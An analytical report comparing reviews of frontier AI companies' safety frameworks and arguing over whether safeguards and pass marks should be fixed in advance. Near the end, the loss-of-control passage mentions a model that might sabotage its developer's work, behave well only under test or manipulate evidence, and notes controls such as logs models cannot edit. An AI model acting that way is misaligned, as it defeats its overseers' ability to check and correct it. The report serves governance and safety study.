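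The gap between the ceiling and the median is widest for governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%. Banks and airlines have had risk committees and auditors for decades, so AI companies could copy them fairly easily. For risk analysis, the ceiling is only 39% and the median is 17%, which suggests nobody has yet worked out how to do it well.

Applied to safeguards, the same calculation shows where copying would help:

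| Safeguards | Best score by one company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Security: measures | 74% (Amazon) | 74% |
| Security: standard | 63% (Google DeepMind) | 70% |
| Misuse: measures | 40% (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) | 40% |
| Misuse: standard | 43% (OpenAI) | 43% |
| Loss of control: measures | 30% (OpenAI) | 38% |

OpenAI could raise its score for security measures from 40% to 74% by describing its controls as thoroughly as Amazon does, and its score for the security standard from 5% to 70% by borrowing from G42 and Google DeepMind. The three leaders on misuse measures could not raise their scores by copying one another, because no company scores higher than they do. To improve, one of them would have to write something no company had yet written, such as a tested pass mark for its filters.

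The 54% figure is probably slightly too high. Scoring involves judgement, so some marks will be a little generous and others a little harsh, and taking the highest of twelve marks on each criterion tends to pick out the generous ones. The study also acknowledges that a practice that works at one company may not work at another.

### Other reviews

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. Safety frameworks were one of six subjects. Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D.

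Four of the nine companies had no framework. DeepSeek and Mistral received an F, while Alibaba and Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu, received a D-. Reviewers gave Alibaba and Z.ai some credit for having dedicated safety teams. Their grade was only one step below that of xAI, which had published four versions of its framework by the end of June.

The panel's comments often match SaferAI's findings. It judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed, praised Google DeepMind's use of RAND levels and complained that companies rarely set numerical thresholds. The panel was harshest about control of very advanced AI, which it graded separately, giving Anthropic and OpenAI a D+, Google DeepMind a D and every other company an F. One reviewer objected to relying on tools that examine what a model is doing internally, because "detection is not prevention."

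AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, scores companies on a wider range of safety practices. According to Stelling and colleagues, it gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% overall. The Future of Life Institute lists AI Lab Watch's last update as September 2025, so it doesn't cover the frameworks companies published in 2026.

METR compares the same twelve frameworks as SaferAI but gives no scores. It describes nine elements that many of the frameworks share, including timetables for evaluations, accountability and a process for updates. This approach can show that a framework covers a subject, but not how well the company deals with it.

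METR's description helps explain some of the low scores SaferAI gave, though. METR notes that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks in particular areas of use instead of focusing only on catastrophes. Cohere left out risks from autonomous models because it considers the research on them immature. SaferAI's criteria penalise that choice, and Cohere came last overall with 8%. However, it received 75% for ranking risks by likelihood and severity, the highest score of any company. The overall score is a fair measure of how well Cohere has prepared for catastrophes, but a poor measure of how carefully it manages the risks it chose to cover.

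The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares company frameworks with established risk-management standards to recommend what future standards for frontier AI should contain. It is therefore more useful for deciding on industry-wide rules than for ranking companies.

These reviews are less independent than they may appear. SaferAI gave the Future of Life Institute the evidence behind its ratings, and the institute's panel used SaferAI's four categories but decided its own grades. Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford initiative, was one of the seven panellists. When the reviewers agree, it may be partly because they started with similar ideas about what a good framework contains.

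### Google DeepMind and Meta

SaferAI ranks Meta just above Google DeepMind, while most other reviews put Google DeepMind ahead. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), an earlier edition of its index, gave the two companies' frameworks the same grade.

| Review | What it assessed | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, overall | Framework text | 20% | 21% |
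| SaferAI, risk treatment only | Safeguards and monitoring in the text | 27% | 20% |
| AI Lab Watch | A range of safety practices | 20% | 5% |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2025 | Frameworks | D+ | D+ |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Frameworks | C | C- |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026, overall | Six subjects, including frameworks | C | D+ |

Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each group of reviewers counted. They scored only the frameworks. Meta's described its threat scenarios and its monitoring of released models in more detail, while Google DeepMind's used more discretionary wording. Other reviewers also considered safety research and the reports that companies publish about their models. The Future of Life Institute also counts whether a company answered its survey, which both Meta and Google DeepMind did.

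This explains AI Lab Watch's scores and the institute's overall grades well, but not the institute's 2026 grades for frameworks alone. For those, the panel considered the same four categories as SaferAI and still graded Google DeepMind above Meta. One likely reason is that both companies had replaced their frameworks in April 2026, so the panel was grading different texts from the ones SaferAI rated. The panellists could also weight the categories however they liked. One considered Meta's coverage of chemical and biological risks inadequate, and a panellist who cared most about those risks could reasonably have marked Meta down heavily.

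SaferAI's ranking of Meta above Google DeepMind depends heavily on how it weights the four parts of its score. With equal weights, Meta leads by less than one percentage point. Google DeepMind is seven points ahead on risk treatment, the part that includes safeguards. If risk treatment counted for 40% of the total instead of 25%, with the other three parts weighted equally, Google DeepMind would lead, about 22% to 21%.

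Meta scored higher overall than Google DeepMind, but by less than the 1.3 points that separated them on a single criterion, their policies on halting development when safeguards fall short. Meta received 50% on that criterion and Google DeepMind 10%, and Meta has since reworded its policy. The order of the two companies therefore shows little, and the scores for particular safeguards are more informative. Google DeepMind was clearer about how strong its security should be, and neither company was precise about safeguards against misuse.

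### Commitments that became weaker

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while SaferAI was assessing them, which let Stelling and colleagues compare the old and new texts. In both cases, some commitments had become weaker without a clear explanation. xAI's scores for outside testing fell after it dropped its promise to have external testers attack its safeguards. The changes at Google DeepMind were spread across several subjects:

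| Subject | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Revising a safety case | It "will be updated" through red-teaming and new threat models | It "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Monitoring after release | Draws on misuse incidents, continued testing, monitoring statistics and new threat models | "post-market monitoring" |
| Threshold for accelerating AI research | Substantial acceleration, for example double the 2020–2024 rate | Substantial acceleration from "historical rates" |
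| Who reviews decisions | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Comparison with competitors | No provision | The extra risk relative to competitors can help justify a release |

The first change is the most serious for safeguards, because attackers keep finding new ways around them. Version 2.0 required Google DeepMind to revise the argument as it learned more, but Version 3.0 let it decide whether to.

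The table shows only what became weaker. The Future of Life Institute lists Google DeepMind's wider coverage of manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment as progress. Whether the framework became weaker overall therefore depends on how a reader weighs wider coverage against firmer wording. SaferAI's comparison covers only two companies, too few to establish an industry-wide trend.

The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers were particularly worried about clauses that let a company relax its rules if competitors are less careful. Each company could then cite the others as a reason to lower its standards.

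The two groups of reviewers describe Anthropic's Version 3.0 differently. Stelling and colleagues use it as an example of how to change a framework openly, because Anthropic published its reasoning at length. One member of the institute's panel thought the change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Both views can be right, because a good explanation helps readers judge a change without restoring the promise the company dropped.

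### How much weight the scores can bear

The biggest limitation is that SaferAI scored what companies wrote, not what they did. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card despite having committed to share its evaluation results. They also checked whether a framework describes a process without judging its quality, so a company could earn credit for hiring outside auditors even if those auditors knew little about AI.

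The Future of Life Institute reviewed companies' practices as well as their written frameworks, but it says it can't assess how much they invest in protecting model weights because they rarely disclose this. So neither review can show whether Amazon (74%) protects its weights better than Google DeepMind (25%). The institute's grades also shouldn't reassure anyone choosing an AI product, because they don't certify how safely a particular model performs, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out.

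Both reviews depend on judgement, and readers can't easily tell how much the reviewers disagreed. SaferAI's researchers revised their scores until few disagreements remained, which makes the results consistent but doesn't show how another team would have scored the same texts. SaferAI did publish its reasons, so readers can challenge individual scores. The institute published averages and kept each panellist's grades confidential, so a C could mean that everyone chose C or that some chose A and others F.

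SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so a second opinion on G42's third place would be useful, but the institute's index doesn't cover the company. The conflict of interest has little effect on the main findings, because without G42 the median would still be 18% and the peer ceiling would fall by only one or two points.

A bigger problem is that at least six of the twelve companies have replaced the frameworks that SaferAI scored: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Naver. Naver, for instance, received 90% for how often it promised to evaluate its models, but its 2026 framework has no fixed schedule. The Future of Life Institute reports that SaferAI updated its separate online ratings in July 2026, so newer scores exist for at least some companies.

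The study doesn't cover Anthropic's Version 3.0, which came out in February 2026, after the assessment closed. Anthropic led OpenAI by only about one point, helped by a score of 50% for its policy on halting development. If the new version scored 10% on that criterion, as Google DeepMind did, Anthropic would lose 1.3 points and probably fall to second place. The institute's panel, which did consider Version 3.0, urged Anthropic to reverse the change to its pause commitments but still gave the company the highest grade for its framework.

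## Whether safeguards should be listed in advance

SaferAI scores developers on the assumption that they should specify safeguards before they need them. Anthropic did so in its first policy but now rejects the practice for future models. Part of the disagreement comes from confusing two kinds of advance commitment. A company can commit to specific measures, such as a filter on every answer, or to the result its measures must achieve. Several of the usual arguments support one kind of commitment much better than the other.

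### The case for a list

The argument has three premises:

1. Outsiders can hold a developer only to what they can check.
2. They can't check adjectives such as "robust".
3. A standard is harder to bend to commercial pressure if the company fixed it before the model existed.

Stelling and colleagues add a reason particular to AI. Older high-risk industries gradually improved their safety practices by learning from accidents, but some AI accidents could be irreversible or global, so developers may not get the chance to learn in the same way.

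The first premise is too strong, because the public also holds companies to promises that are hard to check. Anthropic's earlier policies implied that it would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. GovAI argued that releasing a model without adequate safeguards would therefore have attracted scrutiny from the public and possibly from regulators. Some people lost trust in Anthropic when it dropped the commitment, even though a footnote had already allowed it to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. But a promise to pause is unusually dramatic, and hardly anyone outside the company would notice if Anthropic dropped one of its "noteworthy security controls".

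Independent audits also weaken the first premise. An auditor who inspects a company's systems can find out which safeguards exist, even if the company never promised any. Stelling and colleagues concede this and, on some criteria, give credit for audits in place of firm public wording.

An audit can replace a public list of measures more easily than it can replace a pass mark. An auditor who finds that a company's filter stops 96% of jailbreak attempts can report that figure, but can't say whether the filter passes unless someone has set the required rate. An audit also describes only the safeguards a company has today, so it doesn't show which ones the company will apply to next year's model.

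Outside audits of whether companies comply with their safety frameworks are still rare. Of the twelve companies in the SaferAI study, only G42 and Anthropic firmly committed to outside compliance reviews, and Anthropic limited its reviews to whether it had followed its procedures. Without an audit, a company can list many safeguards and implement few of them. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, includes both clear standards and independent checks that developers meet them.

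Courts and regulators routinely apply standards worded as adjectives, so the second premise is false in general. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung et al., 2024) gives the example of British financial firms, which must show that fair treatment of customers is central to their business. "Fair" works reasonably well there because a regulator can decide what it means, and other firms can learn from the decision. In a voluntary safety framework, the company that wrote "robust" also decides what it means, and this lack of an independent judge is a bigger problem than the adjective. A court applying SB 53 might eventually fill that role, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what would violate a framework.

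### Does an early standard resist pressure?

Anthropic's history is some of the best evidence for the third premise. In its announcement of Version 3.0, the company said its policy had worked as a "forcing function" inside the organisation. To meet the ASL-3 standard for models that could help with chemical and biological weapons, it developed increasingly accurate filters for prompts and answers. It also found that the whole standard was feasible at a reasonable cost.

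This is good evidence for fixing a requirement in advance, but weaker evidence for listing the measures that would meet it. By the time Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, its policy set an outcome standard, requiring protections "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse, and Anthropic chose filters to meet it without the policy prescribing a particular one.

A developer can also weaken an early standard just when it matters. In the same month that Anthropic activated ASL-3, it narrowed the group of insiders that ASL-3 security had to stop. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained example thresholds for dangerous abilities. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, which xAI released that July, exceeded the cyber thresholds. xAI's August framework no longer included them. The draft did not bind xAI, and its thresholds may have applied only to models with safeguards on, so xAI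 didn't necessarily breach it. Publishing the thresholds early didn't prevent the change, but it let anyone compare the two texts and see what xAI had removed.

Pressure can also affect whether a company decides that its model has crossed a threshold. If crossing it would require expensive safeguards or a pause, the company has a reason to conclude that the model is just below the threshold. GovAI reported that Anthropic gave this as one of its reasons for rewriting the policy.

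Evidence about a model's abilities often doesn't settle whether the risk is high or low. Anthropic's models came to pass most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic says it applied the stronger safeguards in these cases as a precaution. A list of safeguards can't make a company take that precaution, because the company must first decide that the list applies.

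### The case against a list

Anthropic's main objection is that specifying safeguards for much more capable models is "overly rigid". In Version 3.4 of its policy, it says it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about what those models will need. Language models were essentially chatbots when Anthropic wrote its first policy in September 2023, but by February 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks by themselves. A list of safeguards written for chatbots might have covered harmful answers thoroughly without limiting which systems a model could log in to.

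Defences change too. For several years, developers taught models to refuse harmful requests mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. By 2024, Schuett and colleagues could cite research suggesting that acting on the model's internal representations of harmful behaviour might work better. A binding clause from 2022 requiring the older method could have kept companies using it after a better one existed.

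Fixed lists can also take effort away from better measures. If a binding list had included the redundant training-data check that Anthropic has stopped running routinely, staff would have had to keep running it. Companies may do what the list requires and stop thinking about the danger. Schuett and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, which gamed emissions rules with diesel cars that ran cleanly in official tests but polluted far more on the road.

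American nuclear regulators had a similar problem. They first set specific requirements for power plants, but these failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident, and many people considered them too burdensome. From the 1990s, the regulators moved towards broader principles. Schuett and colleagues caution against a simple comparison with AI, because the US military developed nuclear technology and nuclear regulators initially knew more than the industry did, whereas most AI expertise is inside the companies.

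These objections are serious, but they don't quite fit what Anthropic gave up in Version 3.0. The company had described its ASL-2 and ASL-3 safeguards in detail and found that it could implement them. It says it had left ASL-4 and higher levels "largely undefined". Anthropic never wrote a detailed list for those levels, so it can't have learned from experience that one was too rigid.

Anthropic worried mostly about how strict the higher levels were. It might have needed security that could keep out the most capable states, which RAND calls "currently not possible" and which would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it honourably declined, saying this would undermine the spirit of the policy. But the difficulty of meeting a standard justifies making it less demanding or conditional on what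 competitors do, and doesn't justify making it vague.

### GovAI's assessment and the option of open revision

Two GovAI researchers, writing in their own names, were at first "rather negative" about Version 3.0 but came to view it more favourably. They considered three options for a company that doubted it would ever pause. It could keep its promise to pause and fall behind its competitors. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its own model added little risk. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer more transparency. They preferred the third, because it is "better to be honest about constraints" than to keep commitments that a company won't follow.

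They still worried that other companies might copy the weaker commitments without the transparency. They also thought Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before it released models above a certain level. Such promises are useful because they are easy to check and won't become outdated when someone invents a better filter.

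The three options concern the promise to pause, but a company can list safeguards without making that promise. It could say, "These are the protections we now think such a model needs, and we may go ahead without some of them if our competitors do." This would be honest about the competitive problem and still give outsiders a standard for judging the company. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry partly serve this purpose, but in many places they are no more specific than the policy they replaced.

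A company can also revise a list. Anthropic revised its policy eight times in under three years, including four times between April and July 2026. A company that publishes new versions this often could remove an outdated control within months and give its reasons, so a rigid list would do much less harm.

A list of safeguards that the company can change at will binds it only partly, but it does prevent the company from dropping a safeguard quietly. The company would have to announce the change, preferably before releasing the model it affects, and employees, customers and regulators could object. Waiting to list safeguards also has drawbacks. OpenAI's framework listed none for Critical models, so the company was still working them out in August 2026, when it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached that level.

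### Who decides that an argument is strong?

Anthropic's alternative to a list is a "strong argument" that a catastrophe won't become significantly more likely. People can agree on how well a safeguard works and still disagree about whether such an argument is strong. Suppose a developer's filters stop 98% of attacks. The developer might argue that few people capable of building a weapon would have the patience to get past them, and a critic might reply that those few people are the ones to worry about.

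Anthropic accepts that developers' views of good safeguards may be "very different". It would like outside bodies to decide which developers must argue for their safeguards and which arguments are adequate, ideally under government rules that are similar across countries. It suggests that, until then, auditors and standards organisations could do some of this voluntarily. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills favours government supervision as the approach that might best manage the risks while still allowing innovation.

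For now, Anthropic's leaders judge the company's own arguments. Anthropic says broader outside review isn't feasible yet because no well-established organisations exist to do it. GovAI's researchers replied that Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to work with them, and that in the meantime it would be "grading its own homework". METR's review of Anthropic's August Risk Report suggests that outsiders can already do some of this work.

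An outside judge would solve only part of the problem, because the judge also needs criteria for deciding. If nobody has said beforehand what a strong argument must contain, the judge has to work that out after reading the developer's best case for release. The first few decisions would be difficult and easy to dispute. If the judge published the reasons, later developers would learn which evidence was enough, and the decisions would gradually become something like a list. Anthropic seems to expect this, since it hopes its recommendations will "become increasingly specific over time".

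### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long debated the same choice, between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 70 miles per hour, settles in advance what people must do. A standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", leaves someone to settle this afterwards. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argues that rules usually take more work to write, because someone has to decide in advance exactly what they require. Standards usually take more work to use, because people have to work out what they mean before acting, and a judge has to do so again afterwards.

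Writing a precise safeguard clause can save staff time if a company applies it to enough models. In an invented example, a precise clause takes 100 days of staff time to write and 2 days to check each new model against, while a vague clause takes 10 days to write and 20 days per model to decide what it requires. After five models, both have taken 110 days (100 + 5 × 2 and 10 + 5 × 20). From the sixth model onwards, the precise clause takes less time in total, provided the company doesn't have to rewrite it before then.

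The case for precise clauses is stronger for dangers that come up with every release, such as jailbreaks that obtain help with known weapons. Standards are better suited to abilities that no model has yet, because the company might use a precise clause once and then have to replace it.

Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it requires. An engineer who reads "run the classifier on every answer" knows what to build, but would have to guess what "apply robust safeguards" requires.

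He also separates when a requirement's content is settled from how detailed it is. A requirement can be simple and settled early, like a speed limit, or complex and settled late, like a judgement on a long safety case. A company can address the common criticism that rules cover some harmless cases and miss some dangerous ones by adding detail and exceptions to its list before the model exists.

Voluntary frameworks differ in an important way from the legal standards Kaplow discusses, which an adjudicator eventually interprets. Under a voluntary framework, the company writes the standard, interprets it and decides whether it has complied. It avoids the work of writing a precise clause and leaves much of the work of interpreting the vague one to outsiders.

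### From principles to rules

In July 2024, Schuett and colleagues, most of them at GovAI, applied this debate to government regulation of advanced AI. They treated precision as a matter of degree and recommended more precise requirements for some practices than for others.

| Practice | How specific the requirement should be | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Company policies that link dangerous abilities to safeguards | Abstract for now | Experts disagree widely about which safeguards suit which abilities |
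| Security, including protection of the weights | In the middle | Attacks specific to AI are uncertain, but national security experts know a lot about defending secrets |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Abstract about methods, though standards bodies could set objectives such as a level of resistance to jailbreaks | The best techniques will probably change |
| Reporting information about models | Quite specific | Governments know roughly what to ask for, and companies have reasons to withhold it |

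They recommended starting with broad principles and making the rules more specific as good practices emerged. This recommendation assumed, among other things, that the risks were poorly understood, that developers were best placed to invent new safeguards, and that regulators could judge a company's practices more easily than they could write detailed rules. They said that more specific rules might be better if any of these assumptions was wrong.

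A company couldn't fairly use this paper to defend a vague framework, because the paper is about what governments should require. When a government sets only a principle, the company has to work out the details, and the paper describes company policies as where developers specify their safety measures. If the law requires "acceptable" risk and the company promises "appropriate" safeguards, neither has specified what the safeguards are.

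The case for leaving requirements abstract is also much weaker without close oversight. Schuett and colleagues wanted regulators to have powers to obtain information and correct bad practices, and suggested that some regulators might even work permanently in developers' offices. They were unsure whether developers' commercial incentives to underinvest in safety favour rules or principles. Rules might be better because companies can't be trusted to interpret principles, but principles might be better because companies would look for loopholes in rules.

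Some of the uncertainty has also shrunk since 2024. Anthropic reports that several companies now use filters against biological weapons similar to its own. This reasonably suggests that the practice is ready for a more specific requirement, even if the best filter design is still changing.

### A middle course

A framework could fix the outcome and a pass mark, list the measures the company currently uses, and record every change. An invented clause on biological weapons might have four parts:

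- **Outcome:** people using the public service cannot get meaningful help with building a biological weapon.
- **Pass mark:** before release, an outside laboratory spends 500 hours attacking the model. No single jailbreak it finds may obtain answers to more than 5% of a fixed set of prohibited questions.
- **Current measures:** a classifier on every prompt and answer, monitoring of accounts, and a public bounty for jailbreaks.
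- **Changes:** the company may replace a measure after publishing its reasons and repeating the test. It may not lower the pass mark for a model that it has already started testing.

The last part deals with both rigidity and commercial pressure. Engineers can drop a useless measure quickly, because the outcome and the pass mark stay the same. But executives worried about a model's launch date can't make the test easier for that model.

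Most of these parts already exist somewhere. The EU Code has a rule on replacing security controls, G42 pairs objectives with measures, xAI previously set a limit on dangerous answers, and Anthropic keeps a changelog. No major developer's framework appears to combine all four for misuse.

This approach would still depend on a good test. The laboratory would need to keep the questions secret from the company and replace them regularly, which would make results harder to compare from year to year. Someone would also have to choose the 5% figure, and there is no agreed way to work out how much risk a given percentage leaves.

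Listing safeguards in advance would help least with loss of control. Nobody has a convincing pass mark for tests of whether a model will sabotage its developer's work, since a capable model might behave well only in tests or, as Anthropic warns, manipulate the evidence. A company could still list practical controls, such as logs that models can't edit and limits on what models can access. But it would probably need a reviewed argument, rather than a score, to show that the controls were enough.

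A company also can't specify how well safeguards must work against a danger it hasn't thought of. Nine of the twelve frameworks in the SaferAI study scored zero for processes to find unknown risks, and the other three scored at most 10%.

Finally, openness doesn't remove competitive pressure. A company could follow the clause and still lower the pass mark for its next model, explaining in the changelog that a rival had released a similar model with weaker safeguards. GovAI's researchers agree with Anthropic that this collective problem is real, and argue that Anthropic's own reasoning implies it should push harder for regulation. A minimum standard that applied to every developer would remove that excuse, but companies can't impose one on each other through their own frameworks.
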